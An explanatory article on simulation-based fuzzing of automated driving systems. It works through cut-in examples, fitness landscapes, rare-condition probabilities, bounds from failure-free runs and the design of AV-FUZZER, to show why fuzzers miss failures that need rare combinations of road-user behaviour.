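# Why simulation-based fuzzing of autonomous vehicles can miss failures that need rare combinations of road-user behaviour

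## What a driving fuzzer does and what it can miss

Simulation-based fuzzing is a way to test an automated driving system (ADS), the software that perceives, predicts, plans and controls in place of a human driver. A program called a fuzzer generates simulated traffic, runs the ADS in it, keeps the runs that came closest to failure, and varies them to look for an actual failure. The vehicle that the ADS drives in the simulation is called the ego vehicle. Each test is a scenario: a road layout, the starting positions, and the sequence of actions that the other road users (vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians) carry out.

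Developers also test on closed tracks and public roads, but the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes scenario-based testing in simulation as widely adopted and search methods as a common way to find the scenarios that matter. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, but a single simulated test can last several minutes (Naziri and Stocco, 2025, *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*). A fuzzer therefore tries only a small sample of the scenarios it could build, and which ones it tries depends on how good its search is.

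The software under test usually has several layers. *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which presents one such fuzzer, lists four. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and laser scanners. Perception turns the data into objects with positions and speeds. Planning picks a path, and actuation converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The vehicle then moves, the sensors pick up a changed scene, and the cycle repeats. An error in an early layer may not be visible until it affects the vehicle's movement, as when perception overestimates the distance to a car ahead and the vehicle brakes late. Fuzzers of this kind therefore run the whole ADS and monitor how the vehicle moves.

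In some newer systems, called end-to-end, one neural network handles most of the steps from sensor data to driving decisions. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at a carmaker to rate twelve open questions about ADS testing, and the two rated highest both concerned end-to-end systems. A fuzzer that needs only the simulated traffic and the resulting motion can test either design.

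### The test loop

Yang, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *SimADFuzz*, set out a loop that several driving fuzzers share. With small variations it runs as follows.

1. The fuzzer picks a starting scenario, often a random one.
2. The simulator plays it. At each time step it moves the other road users, sends sensor data to the ADS and applies the commands that come back.
3. An oracle, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure, checks for events such as a collision or a run red light.
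4. If the run did not fail, a fitness function gives it a score for how close it came. The score may use the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and anyone else, the number of times the ego vehicle braked hard, or both.
5. The fuzzer selects high-scoring scenarios and makes variants of them.
6. The variants go back to step 2, until the time budget runs out.

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a two-lane motorway when a merging car, doing 20 m/s in the next lane, cuts in front of it. A lead car further ahead in the ego vehicle's lane is also doing 20 m/s and may brake. The ADS responds to the cut-in by slowing at 2 m/s² until the gap has reopened. If the lead car brakes, the merging car brakes at the same moment at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle brakes half a second later, also at 8 m/s². These numbers are illustrative, but the outcomes below are calculated from them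 using ordinary kinematics.

| Gap at the cut-in | When the lead car brakes | Smallest gap afterwards | Lowest time to collision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | never | 8.8 m | 3.0 s | safe |
| 40 m | 2.0 s after the cut-in | 24 m | 6.2 s | safe |
| 15 m | 2.5 s after the cut-in | 1.4 m | 0.7 s | near miss |
| 15 m | 2.0 s after the cut-in | 0 m | 0 s | collision |

The tight cut-in and the lead car's early braking are each harmless alone, and the crash needs both. It differs by half a second of timing from the near miss, a run that came close to failure without failing. Because such a small change to the near miss produces the crash, the crash is a near-miss failure.

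### Time to collision

The fourth column uses a measure that Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed for detecting near misses in ordinary traffic. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still calls it the most used metric of its kind. Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

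$$TTC = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{follower}} - v_{\text{leader}}}$$

At the tight cut-in, the gap is 15 m and the closing speed is 25 − 20 = 5 m/s, so the time to collision (TTC) is 3 seconds.

*Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) explains that the formula assumes both vehicles hold their speed and is meaningful only while the follower is faster. All three runs with a 15 m cut-in, including the one that ends in a crash, start with the same TTC of 3 seconds because TTC does not account for the lead car. The runs differ only once the merging car brakes. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping (text from Lexploria) makes a similar assumption. It uses TTC to define the cut-ins that a system must handle, provided that the vehicle cutting in maintains its speed, which a merging car does not do if it has to brake for someone else.

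TTC alone also gives a search little guidance outside car following. At intersections it is often infinite, according to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021). The formula uses a simple motion model, which may predict that two vehicles will never be at the same point at the same time even though their paths cross.

### How a genetic algorithm varies scenarios

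Many fuzzers use a genetic algorithm to select and vary scenarios. The algorithm keeps a population of scenarios, scores each one, and builds the next generation from those with better scores.

Selection is usually partly random. In roulette selection, a scenario's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. If the score is 1 divided by the smallest gap, and the population is the three runs in the table that did not fail, the near miss has about an 82 per cent chance of selection at each draw. The tight cut-in without braking has about a 13 per cent chance, and the 40 m cut-in about 5 per cent.

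Mutation randomly changes one element of a parent. If it moves the lead car's braking in the near miss from 2.5 to 2.0 seconds, the next run ends in the collision.

Crossover exchanges material between two parents, for example by swapping one road user for another. Replacing the lead car in the tight cut-in with the one from the 40 m run produces the collision again, this time from two safe parents. But two roulette draws pick that pair only about once in 75 tries. Selecting for closeness to failure concentrates the search on scenarios similar to the near miss and gives few chances to behaviours that are dangerous only in combination. That does no harm in this example, because the near miss leads to the same crash. But when a failure has no near miss close to it, low-scoring scenarios may be the only way to reach it.

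Two additions to the basic algorithm address this. The fuzzer can use a near miss as a seed scenario and test many close variants of it (local search). When scores stop improving, it can also abandon the current population and start again from new scenarios (a restart). *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a fuzzer built around both.

### Four ways to miss a failure

Even if the collision in the table reflects a real weakness in the ADS, a fuzzer could run for days without reporting it. The cause could be the scenario encoding, the search, the oracle or the simulator.

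The encoding is the set of things that the fuzzer can vary, with their allowed ranges. If the encoding cannot represent a collision, the fuzzer will never find it, however long it searches. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, test highway driving with a single other vehicle, so their set-up could include the merging car but not the lead car. They use one other vehicle because 21 of the 24 critical scenarios in ISO 34502, the standard they follow, involve two vehicles. Kim and colleagues restrict their encoding to keep out crashes that no driver could avoid. They cap the speed of other vehicles at a conservative value such as 20 mph, which would exclude the whole motorway scene, and they don't let a pedestrian stand still until the ego vehicle arrives and then step out. Such limits also reduce what a fuzzer can find. *scenoRITA*, a test generator whose encoding lets every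 property of an obstacle change, produced more violations and more varied ones than rival generators.

Even when the encoding can represent the failure, the search may never find it, because time runs out or the score guides it elsewhere. Yang and colleagues give an example at a T-junction, where a car going straight brakes for one vehicle turning left and then for another turning right. The smallest distances in the two encounters are 5 m and 7 m. A score based on the overall minimum uses only the 5 m, so it would be the same without the vehicle turning right. Counting hard brakings records that there were two, but not where or when they happened. So a scenario with three interacting vehicles can score no better than a simpler one, and the fuzzer may drop it. More search time can help with this problem, but not with the other three.

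Some runs that end in a crash also drop out of the results because the oracle does not count them. Humeniuk and colleagues discard a collision as invalid if the other vehicle cut in at less than a safe distance. With their formula and settings, the speeds in the motorway scene require a gap of 32.5 m, so their oracle would discard a collision after a 15 m cut-in as the merging car's fault. The rule is defensible, because without it a search tends to fill up with reckless drivers ramming the ego vehicle. But here it also discards a failure the ADS could have avoided. If the ADS had slowed at 4 m/s² from the moment of the cut-in, instead of 2, it would have stopped about 16 m short. Other failures involve no contact at all, so a collision check would miss them. Song and colleagues describe a tool with a special oracle for one such failure, deadlock, in which several automated vehicles each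 wait for another to move.

The simulator can also hide a failure if it does not reproduce what would happen on the road. If the simulated ego vehicle can brake at 8.5 m/s² instead of 8, the collision in the table becomes a stop about 20 cm short. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that the same test can end differently when repeated in one simulator or moved to another. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) notes the opposite problem, that failures in a simulator often do not transfer to the real world.

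### Finding failures and covering them

The failure region is the set of scenarios that the fuzzer can express and in which the ADS fails. In the motorway scene, if the lead car brakes T seconds after the cut-in, with T no more than 2.5, the ego vehicle crashes whenever the cut-in gap in metres is below 23.25 − 2T − 0.75T². No real ADS comes with such a formula, but this simplified example shows why a long list of failures can describe the failure region poorly.

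A fuzzer that found the collision at 15 m and 2.0 seconds could go on to report dozens more at 14.8 m, 15.1 m and so on, all from one corner of the region. A cut-in at 22 m also ends in a crash if the lead car brakes within half a second, but nothing on the fuzzer's list would reveal it. If developers fixed the listed failures by making the ADS brake harder whenever a car cuts in closer than 18 m, the crash at 22 m would still happen.

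A raw count of failures is therefore not very informative. Humeniuk and colleagues grouped roughly 200 distinct failures for each driving system they tested into about 12 patterns. A count can also be too low, because two collisions that look alike in an oracle's output may come from different interactions among road users, as *Bug2Scenario* (2026) points out. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) sets a more demanding goal, that the failures found should spread across the whole failure-inducing area rather than cluster in one part of it.

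Coverage measures how much of a stated set the tests have reached. *WM-Cov* (2026) computes it by dividing each feature of a scenario into bins and taking the share of bins with at least one test. It also counts pairs of bins, on the grounds that driving failures often come from a combination of context and behaviour. In the motorway scene, the cut-in gap could have three bins (under 20 m, 20 to 35 m and over 35 m), and so could the lead car's braking (within 3 seconds, later and never). Three well-chosen runs can fill all six bins, which is 100 per cent coverage of single bins, but they reach only three of the nine pairs.

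Coverage of pairs is a better measure, but still a coarse one. The near miss at 2.5 seconds and the collision at 2.0 seconds fall into the same pair of bins, so a test suite that contained only the near miss would count as covering that pair. Covering a high share of scenario bins also doesn't mean covering a high share of the failure region, whose extent nobody knows in advance. Practitioners have not settled how to deal with this, and Song and colleagues list four open questions: how to set a coverage target, what level is achievable, how to measure it, and how any such figure relates to safety.

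A fuzzing run that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. The ADS may handle everything the fuzzer can express, or the encoding, search, oracle or simulator may have hidden a failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own tool may find nothing either because the ADS is robust or because the search was too short. Fixed test sets have the same limit. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the open-source system Autoware.Universe completed 108 cut-in runs without a collision and passed. That result is good evidence about those cut-ins and very similar ones, but weak evidence about combinations outside the set.

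Regulators require more than simulation to show that a driverless system is safe. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The proposal for a global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, requires manufacturers to test virtually, on tracks and in real traffic, document a safety case, and keep monitoring the vehicles after deployment.

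## Probability and counting: why rare combinations are hard to reach

How hard a failure is to find depends on what share of scenarios fail and on whether the fitness function rewards partial progress towards the failure. There are too many scenarios to try them all, but that only partly explains why fuzzing misses failures.

### How many scenarios there are

As an illustration, suppose two road users each choose one of 12 manoeuvres (keep to the lane, change left, brake hard and so on) at each of five moments. That makes ten choices and 12¹⁰ possible sequences, about 6.2 × 10¹⁰. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a simulation took 3.6 minutes on average. At that pace, running every sequence once would take about 424,000 years. A real encoding can be larger. Li and colleagues' encoding, for example, lets a road user aim for any speed between 0 and 41 m/s.

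However, the number of sequences alone does not show that failures are hard to find. If 1 per cent of the sequences fail, random testing needs 100 runs on average to find a failure, which takes six hours, whether there are 6.2 × 10¹⁰ sequences or a billion times more. Adding a third road user who plays no part in the failure multiplies the number of sequences by 12⁵, almost 250,000, but does not change the share that fail.

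The share of sequences that fail depends on how many of the ten choices the failure constrains. If it needs a particular manoeuvre at three of them and the other seven are free, about 36 million sequences fail, or 1 in 1,728, and random testing takes 4.3 days on average to find one. The 424,000-year figure applies only if the failure needs a particular manoeuvre at all ten choices.

In the motorway scene, the cut-in gap and the moment of braking can take any value in a range, so the number of possible scenarios is infinite. Yet if the gap is equally likely to be anything from 15 to 65 m, and the lead car brakes at a random moment in the 20 seconds after the cut-in, about 1.1 per cent of runs end in the crash. Random testing would find it after 94 runs on average, in under six hours. The share of runs that crash also depends on the ranges the fuzzer's designers chose. If the braking window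 were 60 seconds instead of 20, a third as many runs would end in the crash.

### When several conditions must coincide

Failures become rare when they need several conditions at once. For example, a failure might need a tight cut-in, a lead car that brakes early and a cyclist who blocks the escape route. If these conditions are independent and each occurs in 5 per cent of random runs, all three occur together in 0.05³ of runs, or 1 in 8,000.

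Li and colleagues gave each method they compared 10 hours in each of two road settings. Those 20 hours buy about 333 runs. The chance that at least one of them meets all three conditions is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{8000}\right)^{333} \approx 4\%$$

A fourth condition of the same kind cuts the chance to 0.2 per cent and raises the average wait from 20 days of simulation to 400. Running simulators in parallel shortens the wait, but it takes twenty of them to offset one extra condition.

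Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the three conditions are independent, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. In real traffic, a lead car's braking makes the car behind it brake too, so the two events together are hardly rarer than the first alone. The failure would occur in 1 run in 20 if the three conditions always occurred together, and never if two of them excluded each other. A fuzzer that scripts each road user separately comes closest to independence, because nothing in the script makes one driver react to another, so multiplication gives a fair first estimate. If the simulated drivers respond to each other, the estimate could be too high or too low.

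### What the score rewards

These figures assume blind sampling, but a fuzzer uses a fitness function to guide its search. Suppose the function gives a better score for each condition that holds, and the search keeps that condition while varying the rest. The fuzzer then needs about 20 runs to find each of the three conditions, or about 60 in total, instead of 8,000.

If two of the conditions change the score only when both hold, a run with one of them scores the same as a run with neither, so the search does not favour it. The search has to hit the pair by chance, at 1 in 400, and reaching all three conditions takes about 420 runs (400 for the pair and 20 for the third). If the score changes only when all three hold, the fuzzer does no better than random testing.

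| Score improves with | Expected runs | Simulation time | Chance within 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| each condition separately | 60 | 3.6 hours | over 99.9% |
| one condition alone, the other two only as a pair | 420 | 25 hours | 54% |
| only all three together | 8,000 | 20 days | 4% |

In general, if the fuzzer's score rewards each condition separately, the numbers of simulations needed to find each one add up. If the score rewards the conditions only when they occur together, those numbers multiply. The difficulty of the search therefore depends less on the total number of conditions than on the size of the largest group that must occur together before the score improves.

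The figure of 60 runs is idealised because it assumes that the search works on one condition at a time and knows which part of the scenario to change. If each variant changes one of ten choices picked at random, most variants alter something irrelevant, and the total rises to about 370 runs, or 22 hours. Variants can also undo progress the search has already made, but neither complication brings the total close to 8,000 runs.

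Theorists of search algorithms study the same contrast in a purer form. A string of n bits stands for n conditions, with a 1 for each condition that holds. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) defines two standard test functions:

$$\text{OneMax}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \qquad\qquad \text{Needle}(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

OneMax counts the conditions that hold, while Needle is 1 if all of them hold and 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm for comparing them keeps a single string of n bits, flips each bit with probability 1/n, and adopts the new string if it scores at least as well. The expected number of tries grows only slightly faster than n on OneMax, but is about 1.58 × 2ⁿ on Needle. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) cites the Needle result from Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer. For 20 conditions, the algorithm needs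 about 1.7 million tries on Needle, compared with about 1.0 million for blind guessing. It does worse than guessing because it flips no bits in roughly 37 per cent of its steps and tests the same string again.

*Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) analyses an intermediate case, Block-LeadingOnes, in which the bits come in blocks and the score rises only when a whole block is complete. The algorithm spends time on each flat stretch in proportion to its size, whatever its shape. The 400 in the table is the same effect on a small scale.

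Ordinary software fuzzers have this problem too. *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, from the University of Melbourne's SWEN90006 course notes, uses the example of a program that crashes only on the four-character input "bad!". If the program checks the characters one by one, each correct character makes it execute new code. The fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code, so it finds the crash within thousands of tries. If the program compares all four characters in a single step, a partly correct input reaches no new code, and each random input has a 1 in 2³² chance of causing the crash, about 1 in 4.3 billion. *ROSA* (2025), on finding hidden back doors in programs, describes the usual remedy, which is to split the long comparison into single-byte comparisons so that partly correct inputs reach new code again. A driving fuzzer has no such comparison to split, because the joint condition is in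 the traffic and the way the ADS responds to it. The designer therefore has to write a fitness function that gives a higher score to scenarios that meet part of the condition.

Sometimes a simple distance score already gives that credit. In the motorway scene, a 40 m cut-in with no braking leaves a smallest gap of 33.8 m. Early braking by the lead car reduces this to 23.8 m, and a tight cut-in without the braking reduces it to 8.8 m. Each condition improves the score by itself, so even a simple fuzzer that minimises distance should move towards the crash. Failures are harder to find when their conditions do not each improve the score by themselves.

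### Flat and misleading landscapes

In a fitness landscape, each scenario is a point on a map, and its score is the height at that point. The search moves uphill where it can. If neighbouring scenarios all have the same score, the landscape is flat and the search has no direction to follow. The landscape is misleading where scores improve in the direction away from a failure.

One of the crashes that Li and colleagues found shows how a flat area can arise. The ADS mistook two vehicles driving side by side for a single vehicle in the next lane, and accelerated towards the one in its own lane until it was too late to stop. If one of the vehicles were ten metres further back, the ADS would presumably detect both and slow down, and the distances would not indicate that a similar arrangement could cause a perception error. The search would therefore line the vehicles up only by luck, or because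 some other effect of their positions happened to improve the score.

The fitness function can also create flat areas. The smallest-distance score does this at the T-junction, and time to collision does it wherever it is infinite. A score that recorded only whether a crash happened would have the same shape as Needle, flat everywhere except at crashes.

It is hard to say how common flat areas are in driving. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) measured them for 7,029 branches (points where a program takes one path or another) in ordinary Java software. The landscapes were mostly flat, and they had more flat areas when the tests ran a whole system than when they ran one small unit. Much of the flatness came from yes-or-no conditions, which don't indicate how close a test came to meeting them. Driving fuzzers mostly use distances and times, which vary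 smoothly, so their landscapes are probably less flat. But an ADS also makes many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to overtake or whether an object is a vehicle, and a distance score may not change until one of those decisions does.

A misleading landscape is worse for a search than a flat one. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s on a clear road when a van that has been indicating on the hard shoulder pulls out 45 m ahead, almost at a standstill. A careful driver would have slowed down for the indicator, but the ego vehicle does not. With the same braking as before (half a second's delay, then 8 m/s²), it needs 51.6 m to stop, so it crashes. If a slow car in front instead holds the ego vehicle to 15 m/s and leaves at an exit just before the van, the ego vehicle stops with 23 m to spare.

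If the score is the smallest gap to anything ahead in the lane, a slow car improves it by putting something close to the ego vehicle. A clear road scores badly until the van's timing is right. The search therefore keeps the slow car and moves it closer, and each improvement in score makes the crash with the van less likely.

The textbook example is the trap function, whose score rises as fewer conditions hold but is highest when all of them hold. The algorithm described above climbs to the string of zeros, where no condition holds, and can then succeed only by flipping every bit at once. With ten conditions, the chance of that is 1 in 10 billion per step, whereas a random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. A version of the algorithm that adjusts its own mutation rate does better, but *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* gives a bound for it that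 is still exponential, of order 2.34ⁿ log n.

Theorists built these worst cases on purpose, and nobody has shown that driving failures typically look like them. They do show that a guided search has no guaranteed advantage over random testing. It is much faster where the score leads to the failure, about equal where the score is flat, and slower where the score leads away. The landscape can also differ between failures in the same ADS, so a fuzzer that finds some crashes quickly may still have no guidance towards others. Using several scores at once (Pareto optimisation) does not necessarily solve this. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati argue that such a search can still converge on part of the failure region.

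### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, make a related argument about machine learning. They argue that safety-critical events are so rare, and the variables so many, that nearly all the available data contain almost no information about these events. They call this the curse of rarity. They think it, rather than the shape of the distribution, explains the slow progress of autonomous vehicles, which people in the field often blame on a "long tail" of unusual situations. The problem gets worse as vehicles become safer, because a safer vehicle produces fewer of the events needed to improve it further.

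The 2022 preprint of Liu and Feng's paper contrasts the curse of rarity with the better-known curse of dimensionality, a term the mathematician Richard Bellman coined. As the number of variables d grows, the space of possibilities grows so fast that any fixed amount of data becomes sparse. Mapping a reasonably smooth function on a grid to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ evaluations, so ten variables and an error of 0.1 require about 10 billion. The example with 12¹⁰ sequences illustrates this problem, while the failure that occurs once in 8,000 runs illustrates rarity. Either problem can occur without the other. An ADS that crashes in a tenth of all runs is easy to catch however many variables there are, and a failure confined to one millionth of a single variable's range is hard to hit at random.

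Autonomous driving involves both many variables and rare events, and according to the preprint, each makes the usual method for handling the other less effective. Deep learning copes well with many variables, but it needs examples, and rare events supply few. In perception, Liu and Feng say that ordinary cases often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while the standard corrections for unbalanced data handle ratios up to about a thousand to one. Statistical methods for rare events tend to fail when there are many variables. Most scenario-based tests have therefore kept to short scenes with few road users, which are the least likely to contain a rare combination.

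The mathematical core is a theorem about training. A neural network improves by following a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters, and estimates that gradient by averaging over a batch of sampled runs. Let ρ be the share of runs that are safety-critical. The theorem assumes that the other runs contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the size of an individual contribution does not depend on whether the run is critical. Then

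$$\text{variance using all runs} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho} \times \text{variance using only the critical runs}$$

When ρ is 1 in 8,000, the ordinary runs make the estimate's variance at least 8,000 times larger. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential in the rarity, but they define rarity as the number of zeros in 1/ρ, so the variance grows in proportion to 1/ρ.

The theorem's better estimator draws the same runs as the worse one but sets the contribution of every non-critical run to zero. This removes noise but does not find critical runs any faster. With ρ at 1 in 8,000, a batch of 333 runs would contain no critical runs 96% of the time, and the estimate would then be exactly zero. The method's benefit therefore depends on how broadly critical runs are defined. The preprint advises against including only crashes. Near misses in which the vehicle's own action prevented a crash also belong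 in the set, because the network needs both outcomes for comparison. If including near misses raises ρ to 1 in 100, a batch of the same size would contain about three critical runs.

For fuzzing, the argument applies most directly to tools that train a neural network to control the other road users, as Liu and Feng do in their own testing work. A genetic algorithm does not estimate a gradient. The closest equivalent problem arises when every scenario in its population scores about the same, because the scores then give little basis for selecting one scenario over another.

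One objection is that this argument may not apply to fuzzing, because rarity depends on the source of data. Tight cut-ins are rare on public roads because most drivers avoid them, but a fuzzer can put one in every run. In the example with three conditions, that would raise the failure rate from 1 run in 8,000 to 1 in 400. A fuzzer can thus avoid much of the rarity that hampers training on road data, provided that its designers know which conditions to make common. Liu and Feng reply in effect that critical scenarios involving several road users over a longer period are hard to generate even on purpose. That seems right for combinations nobody has thought of, but less convincing for familiar ones such as cut-ins.

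Of the remedies they propose, the closest to fuzzing is to concentrate on data from rare events. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*. Feng is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent test of the argument. They train a model to predict the probability of a critical event from the current state of the traffic, in several stages, each with a higher proportion of rare events than the last. A good prediction could serve as a fitness function and guide the search where a distance-based one is flat, but only towards failures that resemble those in the training data.

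### What zero failures prove

When a campaign ends without a failure, probability does allow a limited conclusion, if the runs were random. Suppose that a share p of the scenarios fail, and that the fuzzer draws n scenarios independently from the same distribution. Each run passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

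$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If p were any higher, a clean result would happen less than one time in twenty. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, such as when a drug trial reports no side effects. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

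A clean set of 333 random runs therefore shows that at most 0.9 per cent of the scenarios fail. The failure that needs three conditions is 72 times rarer than that, at 0.0125 per cent, or 1 in 8,000. Lowering the limit to that rate would take 24,000 clean runs, or 60 days. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a random fuzzer found no failures on the freeway in 10 hours, about 167 runs, which puts the limit at 1.8 per cent. Their guided fuzzer found five failures there in the same time, which is compatible with that limit.

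The same arithmetic applies to driving on public roads. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the research institute RAND that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This distance is 3 divided by the death rate. In *Driving to Safety*, the RAND study that made the calculation, Kalra and Paddock therefore conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before vehicles go on sale.

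Estimating a small failure rate precisely takes far more runs than showing that it is below a given limit. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula by which random sampling needs about 1/(pε²) runs to estimate a failure probability p with a relative error of ε. For a failure probability of 1 in 8,000 and an error of 10 per cent, that is 800,000 runs, or five and a half years of simulation. To reduce the number, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws dangerous scenarios more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

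The derivation does not apply to a guided fuzzer. It multiplies the same factor, 1 − p, n times, which is valid only if every run comes from the same distribution and does not depend on earlier runs. Guided fuzzers are designed to break both conditions. For example, a fuzzer might start from 20 random scenarios and use the other 313 runs to test variants of the best few. If those variants all fall in one small region of the scenario space, they provide almost no information about the rest. Only the 20 random runs then support a bound, and with so few runs the exact formula gives 14 per cent.

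A guided search that finds no failures can also be better evidence than the same number of failure-free random runs, because if the score does lead towards failures, the search would probably have found at least one had any existed. How much better depends on how the score varies across scenarios, which the tester does not know. So 3/n may be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the tester cannot tell which from the result.

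Researchers on ordinary software fuzzing have tried to estimate the risk that remains after a campaign finds no failures. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen only once. If each of 333 random driving runs fell into one type of behaviour, and 12 types appeared exactly once, the estimated chance of seeing a new type in the next run would be 12/333, or 3.6 per cent. The chance of a new failure should be no higher, because a new failure is one kind of new behaviour.

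This method, too, assumes independent random runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, show that when a fuzzer uses feedback, each interesting input it keeps raises its chance of reaching certain errors later, an effect they call adaptive bias. Estimators designed for random fuzzing then greatly underestimate the remaining risk, so an engineer who trusted them might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested three estimators meant for guided fuzzing on eight programs. One underestimated the risk by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by about 2,600 on a typical one. The other two, including their own improved version, overestimated it by factors of roughly 70 and 30. Those fuzzers can execute thousands of inputs per second, whereas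 a driving fuzzer with a few hundred runs has far less data for estimating the remaining risk.

A tester who wants a defensible bound on the failure rate can set aside part of the budget for independent random runs and apply the rule to those alone. A hundred runs take six hours, and if none fails, the bound is 3 per cent of scenarios as the fuzzer draws them. This rules out a common weakness, but the runs would almost certainly miss a failure that needs three uncommon conditions.

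## AV-FUZZER: searching from near misses and restarting

AV-FUZZER, which Li and colleagues presented at a software reliability conference in October 2020, combines a genetic algorithm with local search and restarts. Several later fuzzers build on its design or use it as a baseline.

### Safety potential

The fitness function uses a quantity called the safety potential, δ:

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

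Here d_stop is the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop at its maximum comfortable deceleration, and d_safe is the greatest distance it can travel without hitting anything. Li and colleagues calculate δ both along the direction of travel and sideways, and they count the vehicle as safe only if both values are positive. The fitness of a scenario is the lowest δ during the run:

$$F = \min_t \delta_t$$

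The search tries to make F as small as possible. The fuzzer takes only four measurements per second because the simulator has to pause for each one.

The measure δ comes from *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), which shares six authors with AV-FUZZER. Jha and colleagues used it to find when a hardware or software fault would do the most harm. In one example, a car changes lanes in front of an ego vehicle travelling at 33.5 m/s, and δ falls from 20 m to 2 m. The ego vehicle is still safe, but when the tool corrupts the throttle command, the vehicle accelerates and crashes. When δ is low, little more has to go wrong to cause a crash, so δ is also a natural way to look for near misses.

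The distance the ego vehicle can travel without a collision depends on what the vehicle ahead does next, which the definition does not specify. Jha and colleagues define d_safe as the current distance to the closest object in the ego vehicle's path, and Li and colleagues cite that model as similar to their own. Another version would add the distance the vehicle ahead would travel if it also braked. The table applies both versions to the motorway scene, assuming every vehicle can brake at 8 m/s².

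| Gap at the cut-in | When the lead car brakes | Outcome | Lowest δ, current gap only | Lowest δ, adding the merging car's stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | never | safe | −24.1 m | 0.9 m |
| 40 m | 2.0 s after the cut-in | safe | 0.9 m | 23.8 m |
| 15 m | 2.5 s after the cut-in | near miss | −24.1 m | 0.9 m |
| 15 m | 2.0 s after the cut-in | collision | −24.1 m | −1.3 m |

If d_safe is the current gap, all three tight cut-ins get the same score, because δ is lowest at the moment of the cut-in, before the lead car does anything. Adding the merging car's stopping distance separates the crash from the other two, but the near miss still scores no better than the harmless run. A fuzzer using either score would choose a tight cut-in as a seed and then have to add the lead car's braking by chance.

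The smallest gap between the vehicles does distinguish the three runs (8.8 m, 1.4 m and 0 m), and the released software may use a score closer to that gap. Kim and colleagues, who examined the code, describe its fitness function as the longitudinal distance from the ego vehicle to the other vehicles. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing*, describe it as the farthest the ego vehicle can move without a collision, which is d_safe without d_stop. But both scores ignore the ego vehicle's speed, so a 10 m gap in a traffic jam counts the same as a 10 m gap on a motorway.

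### How the search runs

AV-FUZZER's user chooses the road, the other vehicles and their starting positions, and the fuzzer varies only what those vehicles do. A vehicle can speed up or slow down to a target speed, follow its lane, or change lanes. According to Kim and colleagues, the code uses two other cars, always starts them from the same positions, and divides each run into five time slices. Each car has one target speed and one manoeuvre per slice, so a scenario is ten pairs of speed and manoeuvre, much like the earlier example with 12¹⁰ sequences.

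The main search begins with random scenarios in which every vehicle starts out safe. In each generation, a scenario has a 0.3 probability of mutation, which changes one manoeuvre, and a 0.4 probability of crossover, which swaps one car. Li and colleagues chose these rates because they led to violations soonest in their tests. Roulette selection, which favours high scores, then picks the next generation. Because the search aims for a low δ, the program must convert δ into a score that rises as δ falls, but the paper does not give the conversion.

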